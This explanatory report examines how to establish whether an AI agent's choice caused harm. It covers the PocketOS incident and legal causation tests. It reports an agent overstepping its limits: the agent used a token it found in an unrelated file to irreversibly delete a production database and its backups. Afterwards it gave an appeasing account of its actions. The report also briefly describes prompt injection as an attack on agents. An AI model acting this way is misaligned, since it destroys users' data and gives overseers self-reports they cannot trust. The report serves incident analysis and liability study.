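# Reconstructing whether an AI agent's choice caused harm

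## What does it mean to say that an agent's choice caused a harm?

Reconstructing an AI agent incident means establishing what the agent did, what led it to do so and whether the harm would have happened anyway. The work draws on accident investigation, software engineering and the law of negligence, and demand for it is recent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counted 63 public incidents in 2025 that traced back to an action the agent itself chose, and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Many of these were demonstrations by researchers or tests by vendors, but 72 of the 199 did harm in ordinary use.

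An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command or delete a file, known as a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. The full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results on one task is a run, or trajectory. A log, or trace, is whatever the software stored of the run. It may omit much of what shaped the run, such as the agent's standing instructions or the exact version of the model. Many models also write out reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought, but this text may not reflect what drove the action.

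### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

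The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail did not fit. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that gives access to another company's service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its cloud provider. According to Crane, nobody at PocketOS knew that it could do anything more. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the volume, or block of cloud storage, that held the production database, the live records of PocketOS's customers. Railway's system did not require confirmation. It also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the command deleted them too, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

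The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces his announcement and adds that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had yet made a statement. Crane wrote his long post before the recovery, so it lists the losses as they stood that Saturday.

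Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He prints the same command as Crane and explains that deleting a volume through the API (the interface that other programs use) took effect at once, whereas customers who deleted one through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had off-site disaster backups throughout, but the deletion made backups look unavailable on screen. The company has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

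Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that reach only one workspace or one project, and says that the token in this case had access to the entire account because Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. His account is more accurate on projects and environments. But apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, nothing on his list would have given PocketOS the token it needed, one that could manage domains but not delete storage.

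After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. The press called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of cause. The model generated it afterwards in answer to an angry customer, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents tend to produce text that appeases the user. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in *git*, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the agent was reportedly under instruction not to touch production, but Crane's post quotes no such instruction. Checking whether the agent broke its rules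 therefore requires the text of those rules.

### Four questions in one sentence

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries that it does not endorse as its own view. One entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete. That phrase combines four questions: whether the action caused the loss, what caused the action, whether a competent actor in the agent's place would have acted differently, and who is accountable for the loss. Each question needs different evidence, and some are more settled than others.

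The agent's action caused the deletion, which is about as certain as anything in the case because the customer and the provider agree on the command. The database was not permanently lost. The harm was a weekend of disruption, and its length had other causes, since Railway held a usable copy throughout but, more than 30 hours in, could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two similar deletions. Replit's coding agent wiped a production database in July 2025, and the platform's rollback restored it. Another coding agent destroyed the database of DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and Amazon's support staff found an internal snapshot a day later. In all three cases, a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. The agent's choice explains the deletion, but the amount of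 damage depended heavily on the infrastructure around the agent.

The cause of the action is much less clear. Possible causes include the credential mismatch, the token within reach, the wording of the rules, the model's training and chance. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, treats agent failures as failures of a system in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. That is a sensible starting point, but it does not show an investigator which factor mattered in a particular incident. Crane published the command and the confession but not the log of the run, which an investigator would need to begin answering that question.

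Abdelwahab argues that a competent person in the agent's place would know production from staging and would stop to ask for help after a mistake. That may be so, but a human engineer might have shared much of the agent's ignorance. The people at PocketOS did not know what their own token could do, and Crane had not known about the line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It is harder to picture a competent engineer trying to fix a login problem by deleting storage with a key from an unrelated file, without looking anything up. A warning was available in Railway's API documentation, which describes the deletion as permanent and which a Railway employee cites in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April.

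Law and contract determine who must answer for a harm, and the other three answers do not settle it. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. *Gone in 9 seconds*, published by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, and that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." In an earlier and simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. Leung and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and made the airline pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The law is less settled for agents that act on their own. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous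 AI remained an open question.

### Counterfactuals need a stated alternative

On the usual reading, "the agent's choice caused the outage" means that the outage would not have happened without that choice. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To evaluate it, we have to specify what the agent would have done instead at that step, because some alternatives might also have led to an outage.

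The counterfactual "had the agent not deleted the volume" removes one tool call and changes nothing else, so the outage disappears almost by definition. But the run continues, and an agent that still faces the same mismatch and still has the same token might send the same command three steps later.

If we say "had it asked first", the outcome depends on how a person would have answered, and therefore on how the agent worded the request. Crane would surely have refused permission to delete the production volume. But in its later account, the agent said it took the volume to be a staging volume. If it had described it that way, someone might well have said yes, and the database would still have been lost.

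The counterfactual "had a human done the task" replaces the agent from the start. The human might have known the right credential and never looked for a token. Or the human might have made the same mistake through the dashboard, with 48 hours to undo it. In the second case, the 48-hour window would have prevented the loss, so the better outcome wouldn't show that the human had better judgment.

None of these is the single correct counterfactual. An engineer looking for a fix will want to know what a narrower token would have changed, while a court will usually want to know what would have happened if someone had behaved as they should. Anyone who reports a finding therefore has to say which alternative it assumes.

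### Breach and causation

Breach means falling below a standard of conduct. Causation means making a difference to the harm. Either can occur without the other. Suppose that an agent ought to ask before any destructive action, that it failed to ask, and that the person in charge would have approved. The failure is a breach, and it changed nothing. Now consider the domain token. Had PocketOS never created it, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume, so creating it made a difference. Yet making a key to manage one's own web domains is an ordinary thing to do, and Railway gave no warning of its wider powers. (Leaving it in a file where an agent could read it is more debatable.)

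In negligence cases, courts combine the two ideas by asking whether the harm would have occurred if the defendant had met the standard, so the standard determines which alternative to compare with what happened. The defendant would be a company or a person, since the agent has no legal standing. Each possible defendant needs a separate comparison, such as whether the harm would have occurred if Railway had required confirmation, if Cursor had had a guardrail that worked, or if PocketOS had secured its token.

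Lawyers also distinguish factual cause from legal cause. A factual cause is anything that made a difference to whether the harm happened, and any harm has many of them. In the PocketOS case, they include the credential mismatch and PocketOS's decision to use a coding agent at all. Legal causes are the factual causes for which the law will hold someone responsible. The tests vary between legal systems, but courts ask, for instance, whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct or whether someone else's independent act came in between.

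### A small causal model

A structural causal model makes the factual part of this explicit. It is a set of variables with an equation for each, which computes that variable from its direct causes. To answer a counterfactual question, one replaces a single equation with a fixed value, leaves the others as they are, and recomputes. For PocketOS, let each variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *T*: a token that can delete the production volume is within the agent's reach.
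- *D*: the agent sends the delete command.
- *L*: PocketOS loses its live database for the weekend.

The simplest equations that fit the events are *T* = 1, *D* = *T* and *L* = *D*.

| Case | *T* | *D* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *D* to 0: the agent does not send the command | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *T* to 0: the token is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting *D* to 0 leaves *T* at 1, because the token would still have been in the file if the agent had held back. Setting *T* to 0, however, changes *D*. The equations run only from cause to effect, a direction that ordinary algebra does not capture.

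The equation *L* = *D* describes Railway's system as it stood that week. We can represent the later repair by adding a variable *W*, which is 1 if the API delays deletion by 48 hours, so that *L* = *D* × (1 − *W*). If *W* is 1, the agent's command causes no loss, assuming someone undoes the deletion in time. That assumption is fair here, since Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. So the agent's command and the missing delay were both necessary for the loss. The model does not rank them, and people who argue over which was the "real" cause are arguing about responsibility.

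The equations also differ in how much evidence supports them. Abdelwahab's description of the API supports *L* = *D*, but *D* = *T* is a guess from one run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same position might not have sent the command on another try. A more accurate equation is *D* = *T* × *U*, where *U* is 1 on runs in which the agent resorts to deletion and 0 otherwise. A single log shows that *U* was 1 that Friday but not how often it would be 1 across repeated runs, which is why investigators try to replay them.

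Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to public reports. They treat a report as the claim that some hazard *H* in the agent's surroundings makes a harm *h* more likely, and for a given model they define the effect as

Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(not *H*)],

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of merely observing it. For the Replit deletion, the hazard was a set of software tests that shared the production database. They rebuilt the situation offline and ran current models on it. The models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one.

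The zero gives little new information because Wang and colleagues design each control so that even a deliberately reckless agent cannot do the harm in it, and they check this before the experiment starts. The experiment's new result is the figure of one half, a rough estimate of how often *U* equals 1 when the hazard is present. This estimate is for 2026 models in a rebuilt setting, without Replit's logs or the model that made the choice in July 2025.

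## Which legal tests decide whether an action caused a harm?

Courts in the United States begin with the but-for test. Under this test, a defendant's carelessness is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened had the defendant taken proper care.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021) is an example. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs in the spring of 2011, and the patient later died of the resulting disease. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but decided that the negligence had made no difference, so the family lost. The jury apparently believed a defence expert, who testified that the disease was already months old and that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

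The plaintiff has to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that causation is more likely than not. A plaintiff who shows only that a confirmation prompt might have stopped an agent will therefore lose. The same standard applies even when causation is hard to prove. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces a comment that applies it to toxic substances, where plaintiffs often struggle to connect a chemical to a particular illness. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts don't have to follow it, but many do.

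A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause. In *Doull*, the court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the test fails whenever a harm has several possible causes, because a jury can take each alleged cause in turn and ask whether the harm would have happened without it. The PocketOS deletion required the over-powerful token, the agent's command and an API without a delay, so all three are but-for causes.

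### Two commands, one deletion

The test fails when a harm has two causes and either would have been enough on its own. Suppose two companies share a storage volume. One runs a cleanup agent and the other a migration agent, and each agent independently concludes that the volume is obsolete and sends a command to delete it. Both companies were careless because neither made its agent ask before deleting anything.

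Suppose also that the storage provider collects deletion requests and carries them out together at midnight. The cleanup agent's request and the migration agent's request would each have been enough to delete the volume, so it would still have been deleted if only one agent had asked before sending its request. Under the but-for test, neither company caused the loss, which is absurd.

Now suppose the provider deletes data immediately. The cleanup agent's command arrives at two o'clock and destroys the data. The migration agent's command arrives four seconds later, when there is nothing left to delete. This is pre-emption, in which one cause does the damage before another can. Under the but-for test, the cleanup company again did not cause the loss, even though its agent deleted the data. The test would identify the company as a cause if the harm were defined narrowly, as the loss of the data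 at exactly two o'clock, but nobody would sue over losing data four seconds sooner.

These puzzles arise only when different defendants are responsible for the two agents. If one company ran both and had left the same token within their reach, the court would consider what would have happened had the company secured the token, and neither command would have run. The Restatement describes duplicate causes as exceedingly rare. Duplicate causes may be less rare among agents, since copies of one model that read the same misleading file will often make the same mistake.

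### The substantial factor test and its replacement

In *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case that is the classic example of duplicate causes, a railway's fire merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have done all the damage alone, yet the court treated the railway as a cause (Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). The first two Restatements justified such results by calling each fire a "substantial factor" in the harm.

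They also used that phrase for negligence in general, while still requiring but-for causation in almost every case. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court concluded that this had made the test both too strict and too lenient. The word "substantial" suggests that a small but necessary contribution doesn't count. It also lets jurors who are appalled by a defendant's conduct skip the question of whether the harm would have happened without it. A concurring opinion said the test was fair and had served the state steadily, but the majority saw no evidence of steady success and dropped the test even for duplicate causes.

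Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) puts a narrow rule in its place. If each of several acts would alone have caused the harm at the same time, each one counts as a factual cause. Both companies in the midnight example are therefore causes. The rule is easy to apply, but it only stipulates the right answer for one kind of case and doesn't help with the four-second gap.

Nor does it settle who pays. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, sets out how a draft of a later Restatement volume on remedies would divide the bill:

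| The other sufficient cause is | It strikes at the same time | It strikes later, but before trial |
|---|---|---|
| another wrongdoer | both can be liable, and the court apportions | the earlier wrongdoer pays for the whole loss |
| an innocent event | the draft takes no position | the wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to the event |

If the cleanup agent deletes the volume on Friday and a flood would have destroyed it on Sunday, the cleanup company owes only for the two days. If a careless migration agent would have destroyed it on Sunday instead, the cleanup company owes for the entire loss. Sebok finds it baffling that a later flood reduces what the company owes but a later wrongdoer doesn't. The usual answer is that the later wrongdoer owes nothing, because the victim had already lost the volume. If the cleanup company also owed only for two days, nobody would compensate the victim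 for the rest of the loss. This answer is decent, but it rests on fairness to the victim rather than on causation.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general solution in the 1980s, the NESS test. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the harm.

In the midnight deletion, the cleanup agent's request, a working deletion system and a volume with data on it form a set of conditions sufficient for the deletion. The set would not be sufficient without the request, so the request is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the migration agent's request. In the four-second case, the migration agent's command belongs to no such set, because no data was left to delete when it arrived.

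NESS also covers harms that no single agent could have caused alone. Suppose 50 agents from different companies flood a website that crashes when 30 of them are active. The site would still crash if any one agent were removed, so each agent fails the but-for test. No agent could have crashed the site by itself, so each also falls outside the plain words of Section 27. But any 30 of the agents form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set, so all 50 are causes under NESS. The Restatement's commentary describes a similar idea, the causal set, though the court in *Doull* regarded it as an optional aid to thinking and not as a separate test.

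*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) objects that definitions in ordinary English leave people to argue about what counts as a sufficient condition and what counts as part of one. The test may also be circular, since one has to know how deletion works before one can say which set was sufficient. Defenders have replied by making the test formal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) builds a version of NESS out of causal equations and gives conditions under which it agrees with the definition described next, so the two traditions are closer than their advocates once thought. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) combines a formal NESS test with a weak requirement that the cause make a difference, designed to handle pre-emption.

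### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. It repeats the but-for test while holding chosen facts at the values they really had. Given a causal model of the kind used earlier for PocketOS, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

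- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set of variables *W*, possibly empty, such that if we hold *W* at its actual values *w* and change *X* to some other value *x*′, φ no longer happens. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. (*X* may be a combination of several variables.)

To apply this to the four-second case, let *C* be 1 if the cleanup agent sends its command, and *M* be 1 if the migration agent sends its command. Let *Cd* and *Md* be 1 if that agent's command deletes the data, and let *L* be 1 if the data is lost. The equations are *Cd* = *C*, *Md* = *M* × (1 − *Cd*) and *L* = max(*Cd*, *Md*). The middle equation means that the migration agent's command deletes the data only if the cleanup agent's command has not already deleted it.

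| Case | *C* | *M* | *Cd* | *Md* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *C* to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *C* to 0 and hold *Md* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *M* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cleanup agent's command is an actual cause of the data loss. The command was sent and the data was lost, so AC1 holds. Setting *C* to 0 by itself doesn't save the data, so the command fails the ordinary but-for test. But *Md* was in fact 0, so AC2 lets us hold it at 0 while we change *C*, and then the data survives. AC3 also holds because *C* is a single variable.

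Setting *M* to 0 removes the migration agent's command, but the data is still lost. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this, because the cleanup agent's command deleted the data. The two commands together would satisfy AC2, but AC3 excludes the pair because *C* alone satisfies AC2. The migration agent's command is therefore neither a cause nor part of one, which is what most people would say.

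The result is less neat in the midnight case, where the equation is just *L* = max(*C*, *M*). Only the two commands together satisfy AC2, so each command is "part of a cause". A lawyer may find that strange, since Section 27 makes each one a cause outright. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the definition, and that the distinction usefully separates harms that needed both acts from harms for which either act was enough.

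Critics have repeatedly found counterexamples to these definitions. Suppose one agent writes a deletion script for a second agent, which never runs it, and a third agent deletes the data. The 2001 definition would count writing the script as a cause of the loss. The 2005 revision fixed that problem, and further counterexamples led to the 2015 version. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, so he tries only to show that a definition is useful.

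A more practical worry is that the verdict depends on the model. Without *Cd* and *Md*, the model of the four-second case is identical to that of the midnight case. Opposing experts could therefore agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it forces people to argue about which model better describes the world. Evidence can at least inform that argument, since the provider's timestamps would show whether *Cd* belongs in the model.

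Replaying such a case without the cleanup agent's command would show the migration agent deleting the data. To reproduce the third line of the table, the investigator would also have to block the migration agent's command, creating a situation that would never have arisen naturally. The investigator could use the result to identify which command did the damage, but not to predict what would have happened without the cleanup agent's command.

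### What breaks the chain?

Every test so far counts far too many things as causes, so courts narrow the list using legal cause, also called proximate cause or scope of liability. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court requires the harm to fall within the foreseeable risk that the negligent conduct created, and it acknowledges that this limit rests on policy and practical judgment.

To apply the limit, one asks why the conduct was careless. Leaving a powerful token in a readable file is careless because someone might use the token to change or destroy things, so a deletion is within the risk. If a colleague had opened the file and the text editor had crashed, losing an afternoon's work, the file would also be a but-for cause of that loss, but the loss would be outside the risk because preventing editor crashes is not a reason to protect tokens.

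An intervening act is something another person or force does between the defendant's conduct and the harm. It is most likely to break the chain of causation, and so end the defendant's liability, when it is a free and informed choice that the defendant had no reason to expect. It usually does not when the defendant was supposed to guard against exactly that act. We can apply these rules to the real PocketOS example and to two versions of it with small changes to the facts.

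A **misconfigured permission** comes before the agent's action, so it can't intervene between the action and the harm. The agent's unexpected use of the token probably doesn't excuse Railway, which issued it, because preventing unauthorised deletion is the main reason to limit tokens. Crane's account also makes it hard to call the deletion unforeseeable. Railway had promoted a tool for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that this should not be possible and that the company had "evals for this", meaning tests for such behaviour, so the company had foreseen the danger.

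The deletion at PocketOS had no **human approval**. If the agent had asked to delete "the production volume and all its backups" and an employee had said yes, that informed decision would be a strong candidate for breaking the chain of causation, or at least for moving most of the fault to PocketOS. Approval of a request to delete "an unused staging volume" would support either conclusion less, because the employee would have been relying on the agent's description, and a wrong description is one of the dangers that make unchecked agents risky. Approval also carries less weight when a tool interrupts people with so many requests that they approve them without reading. The legal effect of an approval depends on what the person knew when giving it, which a log that records only "yes" doesn't show.

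An **injected instruction** is text that an attacker plants in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, so that the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Nobody has reported one at PocketOS. If the unrelated file had contained one, the attacker's crime would have come between the vendors' conduct and the loss. Courts are more willing to find that a crime broke the chain of causation than that a blunder did. But a company that sells an agent to read untrusted files is expected to plan for this attack, and if it failed to, it could still be liable. Someone who had only caused the original credential mismatch would have a much stronger argument against liability.

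### How much must a developer foresee?

Most arguments about foreseeability are about how to describe what happened. Plaintiffs will choose a description that makes the event easy to foresee, such as "An agent deletes a customer's database with a key it came across." Developers will choose one that doesn't, such as "An agent fixing a login in staging finds a domain token in an unrelated file and guesses wrongly what a storage command will affect."

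Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that courts should lean towards plaintiffs. In Abungu's view, the opacity and unpredictability that developers attribute to their agents result from "abstraction choices" in which developers preferred accuracy and efficiency to systems that people can interpret and predict. Abungu therefore considers it unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability they engineered.

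The proposal concerns personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it would not cover PocketOS's commercial losses. Under the proposal, courts would leave the law unchanged where it already favours plaintiffs on foreseeability. When deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, they would reason in broad categories and accept that agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote, so that liability doesn't become unlimited.

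Abungu concentrates on duty because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it. Some states have already restricted such rulings in another way. Tort Report's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts the Duty Analysis Advocated by the Restatement (Third)* (2009) describes a driver who swerved to avoid a trampoline that a storm had blown onto the road. The trial judge held that the trampoline's owners owed the driver no duty because the accident was not foreseeable. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed and adopted the Restatement's position that judges should not rely on foreseeability to find that a defendant owed no duty.

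Other scholars reach similar conclusions but propose smaller changes to the law. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil wants courts to ask at the proximate-cause stage whether the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing tort law needs refinement, not an overhaul. He points out that tort law already faces uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how the patient would have responded to proper treatment.

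The weak point in Abungu's argument is the idea of choice. A developer can choose to add logs, limits and confirmation steps, but it can't at present choose an equally capable language model that is fully understandable, because nobody knows how to build one. If the objectionable choice is using a language model at all, the argument starts to look like one for strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The broad categories of harm are still sound without the idea of choice. Enough agents have now deleted databases that a developer can hardly call another deletion unexpected.

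### What California has ruled out

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from asserting as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Under this law, a developer cannot bypass foreseeability by arguing that the agent was an intervening actor whose own decision relieves the developer of responsibility.

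The law makes a modest practical change. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the vote, found no example of a defendant using the defence successfully. Its main illustration was the Air Canada chatbot case, in which the airline tried the defence and failed. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology evolves, which is a fair description because the rule is aimed at future arguments.

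The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its purpose but feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers added a clarification in September 2025. Under the final text, defendants may still present the evidence the two groups had asked about, which covers causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

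So a developer cannot argue "the agent did it, not us". It can still argue that the database would have been lost anyway, that no reasonable company could have expected this kind of failure, or that the customer was careless with its tokens. But the foreseeability argument, "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this", is close to "the agent did this on its own", and judges will have to decide when it amounts to the forbidden argument.

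If California law governed the PocketOS case, it would clearly apply to Cursor and Anthropic, which developed the agent and its model. It would also apply to PocketOS if the car rental firms sued, because PocketOS used the agent. Its application to Railway is less certain. Railway only carried out a request from someone else's agent, so it could argue that it had not developed, modified or used the AI and was therefore free to blame the AI for the harm. Railway would still have to explain why there was no confirmation step.

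### Dividing the fault

Once several parties are legal causes, the court has to divide the loss. In most American states the jury assigns a percentage of fault to each party, including the injured party, whose share reduces the award. Suppose, with invented figures, that PocketOS lost $100,000 and that a jury put 50 per cent of the fault on Railway, 30 per cent on Cursor and 20 per cent on PocketOS. PocketOS would recover $80,000. Under joint and several liability it could collect the whole $80,000 from Railway, which would then have to seek Cursor's share from Cursor. Under several liability Railway would owe only $50,000, and PocketOS would bear the risk that Cursor couldn't pay.

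The percentages reflect how badly each party behaved as well as how much it contributed. Halpern describes a measure of contribution alone, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this party. A voter in an 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6, because five others must switch before that vote is decisive. Each company in the midnight deletion has 1/2, and each of the 50 agents that crashed the website has 1/21. A related measure, the degree of blame, averages responsibility over what the party knew or should have known. These figures could constrain an expert's reasoning, but they don't distinguish a reckless company from a slightly careless one, so they can't replace the jury's judgment.

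Division becomes much harder when agents hire other agents. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, considers a chain in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. The harm comes from how the three interact, and no human chose the combination. Three familiar doctrines run into trouble:

- Product liability has rules for makers of component parts, but they assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. Here one agent picks another while the task is running.
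- The rule that makes an employer answer for an employee's acts needs someone who authorised those acts, and the authorisation becomes hard to trace once agents delegate to each other across companies.
- The rules on joint wrongdoers could cover all three companies, but a court can't work out their shares without a record of what passed between the agents.

Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. That seems too pessimistic, since the words "developed, modified, or used" could cover all of them. The bigger gap is that each company can still blame the others' agents, because the law expressly allows evidence of comparative fault. Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handover, a verifiable identity for each agent and a rule for allocating liability, perhaps a presumption that the company whose agent coordinated the work is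 primarily responsible. The logs matter most, because without them the presumption would decide nearly every case. Gaps also remain outside these chains, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential ones for the developers of AI models in particular.

### How ordinary people assign causation

Jurors bring their own sense of what a cause is, and the law often relies on it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with about 690 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without each of them.

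The table shows the average causality ratings from the first three experiments. The effect size is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is large.

| Story | People | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 42 | 80 | 0.78 |
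| The same story, new participants | 56 | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 54 | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 52 | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 78 | 84 | 56 | 0.67 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 82 | 93 | 27 | about 1.8 |

(For the last row the paper prints an effect size of −0.28, which must be a mistake, because its own test statistic implies about 1.8.)

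Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the hack. Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not raise its rating. But when a human ordered the hack and an AI obeyed, or the reverse, participants rated the human as the greater cause.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, added the company that developed the AI. When the developer had skipped its security tests and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the developer's causality at about 82 and the AI's at 73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's almost unchanged. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, with 80 people reading each version. When the AI had chosen the hack, participants rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69. The user's rating fell to 25, from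 51 when the AI was a single system.

These ratings differ from the but-for test, which matters for trials. In the basic story, the AI acts because the user asked it for money, so a lawyer would normally count the request as a but-for cause. But participants gave the user 42 for causality and put the chance of the loss without the user at 38 out of 100. They seem to have mixed necessity with wrongdoing and intention, much as the Massachusetts court feared jurors would when told to look for a "substantial" factor.

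It is unclear how far these findings apply to real trials, because the participants answered alone, without a judge's instructions or any discussion, and every story involved a deliberate crime, whereas the PocketOS agent apparently made a mistake. Still, lawyers can expect the way they divide up the system to affect the result. It would help a deployer's lawyer to discuss the developer, the model and the tool separately, and the plaintiff's lawyer to keep asking what would have happened if the deployer had taken more care.

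## What has to be recorded for an incident to be reconstructed?

To apply any of these legal tests to an AI agent, a court needs to know what the agent did and what information it had at the time. Public incident databases seldom record either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that these databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. The paper proposes a framework that starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could be used to test each one.

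### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their framework borrows from aviation and other industries, where investigators trace the causes of an accident from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake.

System factors stay the same each time someone uses the agent, and include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with planted instructions, are specific to one use. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible course of action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does.

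One incident can involve system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. At PocketOS, the token's excessive permissions were a contextual factor, and the agent's guess that the volume belonged to staging was a cognitive error. If a Cursor guardrail also failed, that would be a system factor.

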